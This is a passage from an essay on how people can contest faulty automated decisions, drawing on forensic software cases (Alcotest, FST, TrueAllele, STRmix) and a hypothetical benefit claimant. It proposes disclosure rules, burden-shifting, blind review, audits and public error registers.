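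The manufacturer's expert identified the fault, and its programmer admitted introducing it. The defence expert's broader criticisms persuaded the court much less. It held that only this fault could produce a false report, and that the Alcotest was reliable if the state met certain conditions. Prosecutors had to recalculate every pending result that involved three samples. They also had to give each defendant twelve documents about the machine and its operator, and future printouts had to show the software version. In *State v. Kuropchak*, the New Jersey Supreme Court ordered a new trial partly because a lower court had admitted a driver's results without the required documents.

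In *State v. Cassidy* (2018), the New Jersey Supreme Court accepted that failing to use a properly certified thermometer during calibration undermined the reliability of the same machine, the Alcotest. Inspecting the code would not have revealed this later problem. A defendant needs calibration records to find that sort of fault.

New York City's medical examiner used its DNA program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), in about 1,350 investigations and resisted inspection of it for more than five years. After a federal judge ordered disclosure in 2016, defence experts found that the laboratory had added a function that ignored some of the DNA data whenever certain frequencies added up to 97% or more. The laboratory had not told the state commission that approved the program, and the function did not follow the method its staff had described in court (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues,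 2019, *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*).

Matthews and her co-authors ran the program with and without this function. The function ignored some data in 104 of the laboratory's 439 test mixtures. They then made 28,000 comparisons with people who had not contributed to the mixtures. The function turned four correct exclusions into false matches and corrected five false matches. Where it changed the verbal label for the strength of the evidence, the change favoured the innocent person 73 times and the prosecution 43 times. The secrecy was worse than the measured effect. New Jersey's Appellate Division later reversed a murder conviction and ordered a new trial, holding that neither FST nor the laboratory's method for testing tiny samples was generally accepted by scientists.

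The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) turned these experiences into a rule. Prosecutors in a murder case relied on TrueAllele, another DNA-mixture program, to link the defendant to a gun and a ski mask. Its maker, Cybergenetics, treated the source code as a trade secret. The court held that a defendant who shows a particular need can see the code of novel DNA software, along with its test records, bug reports and change logs. The judge should consider four things:

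- whether there is a rational basis for the request, including support from an expert;
- how specific the request is;
- how a protective order could safeguard the company's secrets; and
- any other relevant facts of the case.

The court pointed out that intellectual property law protects companies from competitors and "was never meant to justify concealing relevant information" from a defendant. A court order that bars experts from sharing the code provides that protection, but its terms can make the inspection nearly useless. Defence lawyers said the terms offered in *Pickett* would have banned their electronic devices, kept them under constant supervision and made them liable for damages. Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* covers the dispute over access.

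The court overstated what code inspection had achieved elsewhere. It said analysts had found errors in STRmix, a rival DNA program, after a forced disclosure of its code. STRmix (2021) replied that code review had found none of its 14 known faults. People had noticed three from odd results in use, and found the other eleven by repeating parts of the calculation separately. Outside experts had inspected the code three times and missed faults. STRmix's developers have an interest in playing down code review, but this account is detailed and includes an embarrassing admission.

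Federal judges have been less willing to order access. In the Third Circuit case *United States v. Anderson* (2026), the defendant also wanted TrueAllele's code. The National Law Review reports that the prosecution relied on 42 validation studies, eight of them peer-reviewed, and that the court considered the independent testing sufficient. But experts in *Pickett* had told that court that 35 of the 36 studies before it involved the company's staff or law enforcement agencies. They also warned that software can be right on every sample tested and wrong on a slightly different one.

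Tests with known answers are the better way to learn how often a program is wrong, while inspection is better for finding an undisclosed change, as with FST, or a rare fault like the Alcotest's. Ruth probably needs neither, because if the agency restored the letter to her address and ran the model again, the score would fall and everyone could see why.

### Expert help

Ruth cannot hire an expert for a dispute over £7,800. NACDL warns that public defenders also lack the money to hire one in every case, even when their clients could go to prison.

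Access to records is little help to a challenger who cannot pay someone to study them. In *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025), a murder case in the Superior Court of New Jersey, the judge admitted results from the DNA analysis software STRmix after twelve days of testimony and argument. The defence called computer scientists who thought a comprehensive review of the software was essential. The judge noted that none of them had completed one for the hearing, and their criticisms of the documentation did not persuade him.

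One review can serve many people. If an independent examination of Ruth's model cost £200,000, commissioning it for her alone would be absurd, but spread across 10,000 disputed flags it would cost £20 per flag. In *Chun*, one inspection settled the main questions about the Alcotest for the whole state. The court also made the manufacturer offer training to defence lawyers and their experts at a reasonable price.

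The disadvantage is delay. Claims Journal's *New Jersey High Court to Weigh Alcohol Test Reliability* (2013) reports that more than 10,000 drink-driving cases were on hold while *Chun* went through the courts. The stay lasted from January 2006 to March 2008. Lawyers returned to court in 2013, complaining that the state had not revised the software or built the database of test results that the court had ordered. According to Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013), the court ruled that the database complied and again found the test reliable. The state could have avoided much of this delay by having the code examined before it used the machine on anyone.

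### Making the agency prove its case

Suppose Ruth sends a council tax bill showing the discount for living alone. A dishonest claimant could send one too, so the bill does not prove that she is entitled to the money, but it should be enough to make the agency prove that somebody lives with her. The agency can compare the records for 3A and 3B in a few minutes, while Ruth has no right to see her neighbour's.

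If the threshold is higher than that, she is in the position of Robodebt's victims, who had to disprove their own debts.

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive shifts the burden of proof in stages. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

Imagine a patient whose insulin pump delivers an overdose. She has to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the hospital's record of her blood sugar. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect any trade secrets. It must presume that the pump was defective in any of three situations:

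- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The patient shows that the pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the harm.

The disclosed evidence may still be too complicated for the claimant to prove her case. If that makes proof excessively difficult, but she shows it is likely that the product was defective, that the defect caused her harm, or both, the court must presume whatever she has shown to be likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

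The first presumption matters most in disputes about machines, because a company that hides its error log weakens its own case. Marshall and colleagues' 2020 disclosure scheme would create a similar incentive in English courts. Much will depend on how readily judges accept a claim as plausible, and there is no record of that yet.

Even in the EU, the directive would not help Ruth recover her money, because it covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses. For the same reason, a subpostmaster who had paid for a shortfall that did not exist could not have used it to recover the payment. A legislature could apply the same stages to benefit debts and to prosecutions that rely on a computer's figures.

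### A reviewer who decides first

Ruth now gets a review, but a reviewer who opens a file marked "high fraud risk" may see the council tax bill as a clever deception. The officers who compared Alvi Choudhury's face with the burglar's had a similar problem, because they knew the software had picked him.

In a blind review, the reviewer would receive Ruth's documents without the score and record a decision before seeing it. But if the agency sent reviewers only flagged files, the reviewer would still know that the model had flagged Ruth. The agency could prevent this by mixing in unflagged files, which would also show how often reviewers accuse claimants whom the model had not flagged.

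The evidence for this step is indirect. In Skitka's flight simulator study, students without the computer aid noticed far more of the events that the aid failed to announce than students who had it, which suggests that people who form their own view are better at catching a machine's mistakes. But students with the aid did better on the events it handled correctly, so hiding a good model's output would withhold useful information. The reviewer should therefore see the score after recording her decision. If she then changes her decision, she should have to explain what in the file led her to change it.

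A blind reviewer also needs evidence other than the machine's output, and HMRC's staff often lacked such evidence. Ruth's reviewer would need her tenancy agreement, the council tax record and the addresses from before the import.

### Payments during the challenge

If the agency withholds her support during a six-week review, Ruth loses £900 that she needs for rent. She might borrow, fall into arrears or agree to repay a debt she does not owe so that the payments restart. If she won later, she would get the money back but might already have lost her tenancy.

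If the agency keeps paying and she turns out to be living with a partner, it has £900 more to recover. Some people will appeal just to delay repayment. A deadline for the decision and the power to recover the extra money would limit that abuse, although the agency will never get all of it back. It could also stop payments immediately if it had strong evidence from another source, such as a confession.

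HMRC's experience suggests that a short delay to let people respond is workable. When the agency restarted its child benefit checks, it let parents reply before they lost any money, and it still found many ineligible claimants.

### Finding everyone with the same fault

Ruth wins. The agency restores her £150 a week and closes the file, but the import software still drops the letters.

Critics argue that individual appeals cannot expose a systematic error, because few people appeal and each judge sees one case at a time. Suppose the model flags 20,000 people a year, 400 of them because of missing letters. If 5% of those flagged appeal, the tribunal will receive 1,000 appeals, of which about 20 will involve missing letters. If fifty judges share the work equally, about 33 of them will see no such case, 14 will see one, and three will see two or more. A judge who sees only one will probably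 take it for a clerical error.

As the critics say, a single judge can't see the pattern, but it is visible across the appeals taken together. If a clerk recorded why each appeal succeeded, twenty entries about flat numbers would stand out. In Michigan, judges upheld very few of the fraud findings that people appealed, a clear warning that something was wrong with the system. Secret settlements weaken this method. When the Post Office paid Julie Wolstenholme to keep quiet, other subpostmasters lost the benefit of her expert's report.

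Appeals will also miss a fault that mainly affects people who do not appeal, perhaps because they are ill or speak little English. A random audit avoids this problem. If 2% of flags come from missing letters, auditors who fully investigated 150 flags would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of these errors. Once they had traced its cause, they could find the others by searching for addresses with letters. Ruth's appeal could lead to the same search if the tribunal made the agency explain what had gone wrong as well as restore her money.

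Somebody with authority over the agency has to demand that explanation. Public auditors can do so without waiting for a complaint, and they documented the failures at HMRC and Michigan's unemployment agency. An ombudsman can compare complaints about the same organisation, but only if people complain. A group action can force an organisation to disclose records that it would refuse to one person, as the Horizon claimants showed, but the costs took most of their settlement. People like Ruth would do better to use a group action after audits and complaints have failed.

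Finding the people affected can be difficult if the organisation has kept poor records. The New Jersey Supreme Court asked what notification had been given to drivers affected by an official named Dennis, who had calibrated Alcotest machines improperly. A judge it appointed produced a report, but the parties still disagreed about access to a spreadsheet of calibrations on every Alcotest in the state from November 2008 to June 2016. A driver who knew which machine had tested him could use such a list to find out who had calibrated it.

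### Public error registers

A public register would let Ruth learn about the missing letters without having to request the right document. STRmix's *Summary of miscodes*, for example, describes fifteen faults that affected the program's likelihood ratios, the versions that contained them and their likely effect on results. One fault could make the program exclude someone who had contributed DNA. The developers fixed it in one series of versions, then accidentally reintroduced it while making the code more efficient. A lawyer who knows which version a laboratory used can check whether that fault might matter in her case.

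The register also shows how one user's discovery can help others. After a laboratory in Queensland noticed a fault in late 2014, analysts checked potentially affected cases elsewhere in Australia and in New Zealand. In its 2021 reply, STRmix reported 22 instances of the fault among more than 20,000 cases in South Australia and New Zealand. The company says the Queensland laboratory reissued 24 statements, all before the cases came to court.

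The company that makes STRmix writes its own register of faults and judges how serious each one is. A body that regulates or buys such software could require a register and check the entries against the company's internal error log. Ruth's agency might object that publishing faults would show people how to cheat. It could delay publishing an entry until it had fixed the fault, but it should tell everyone the fault had harmed straight away.
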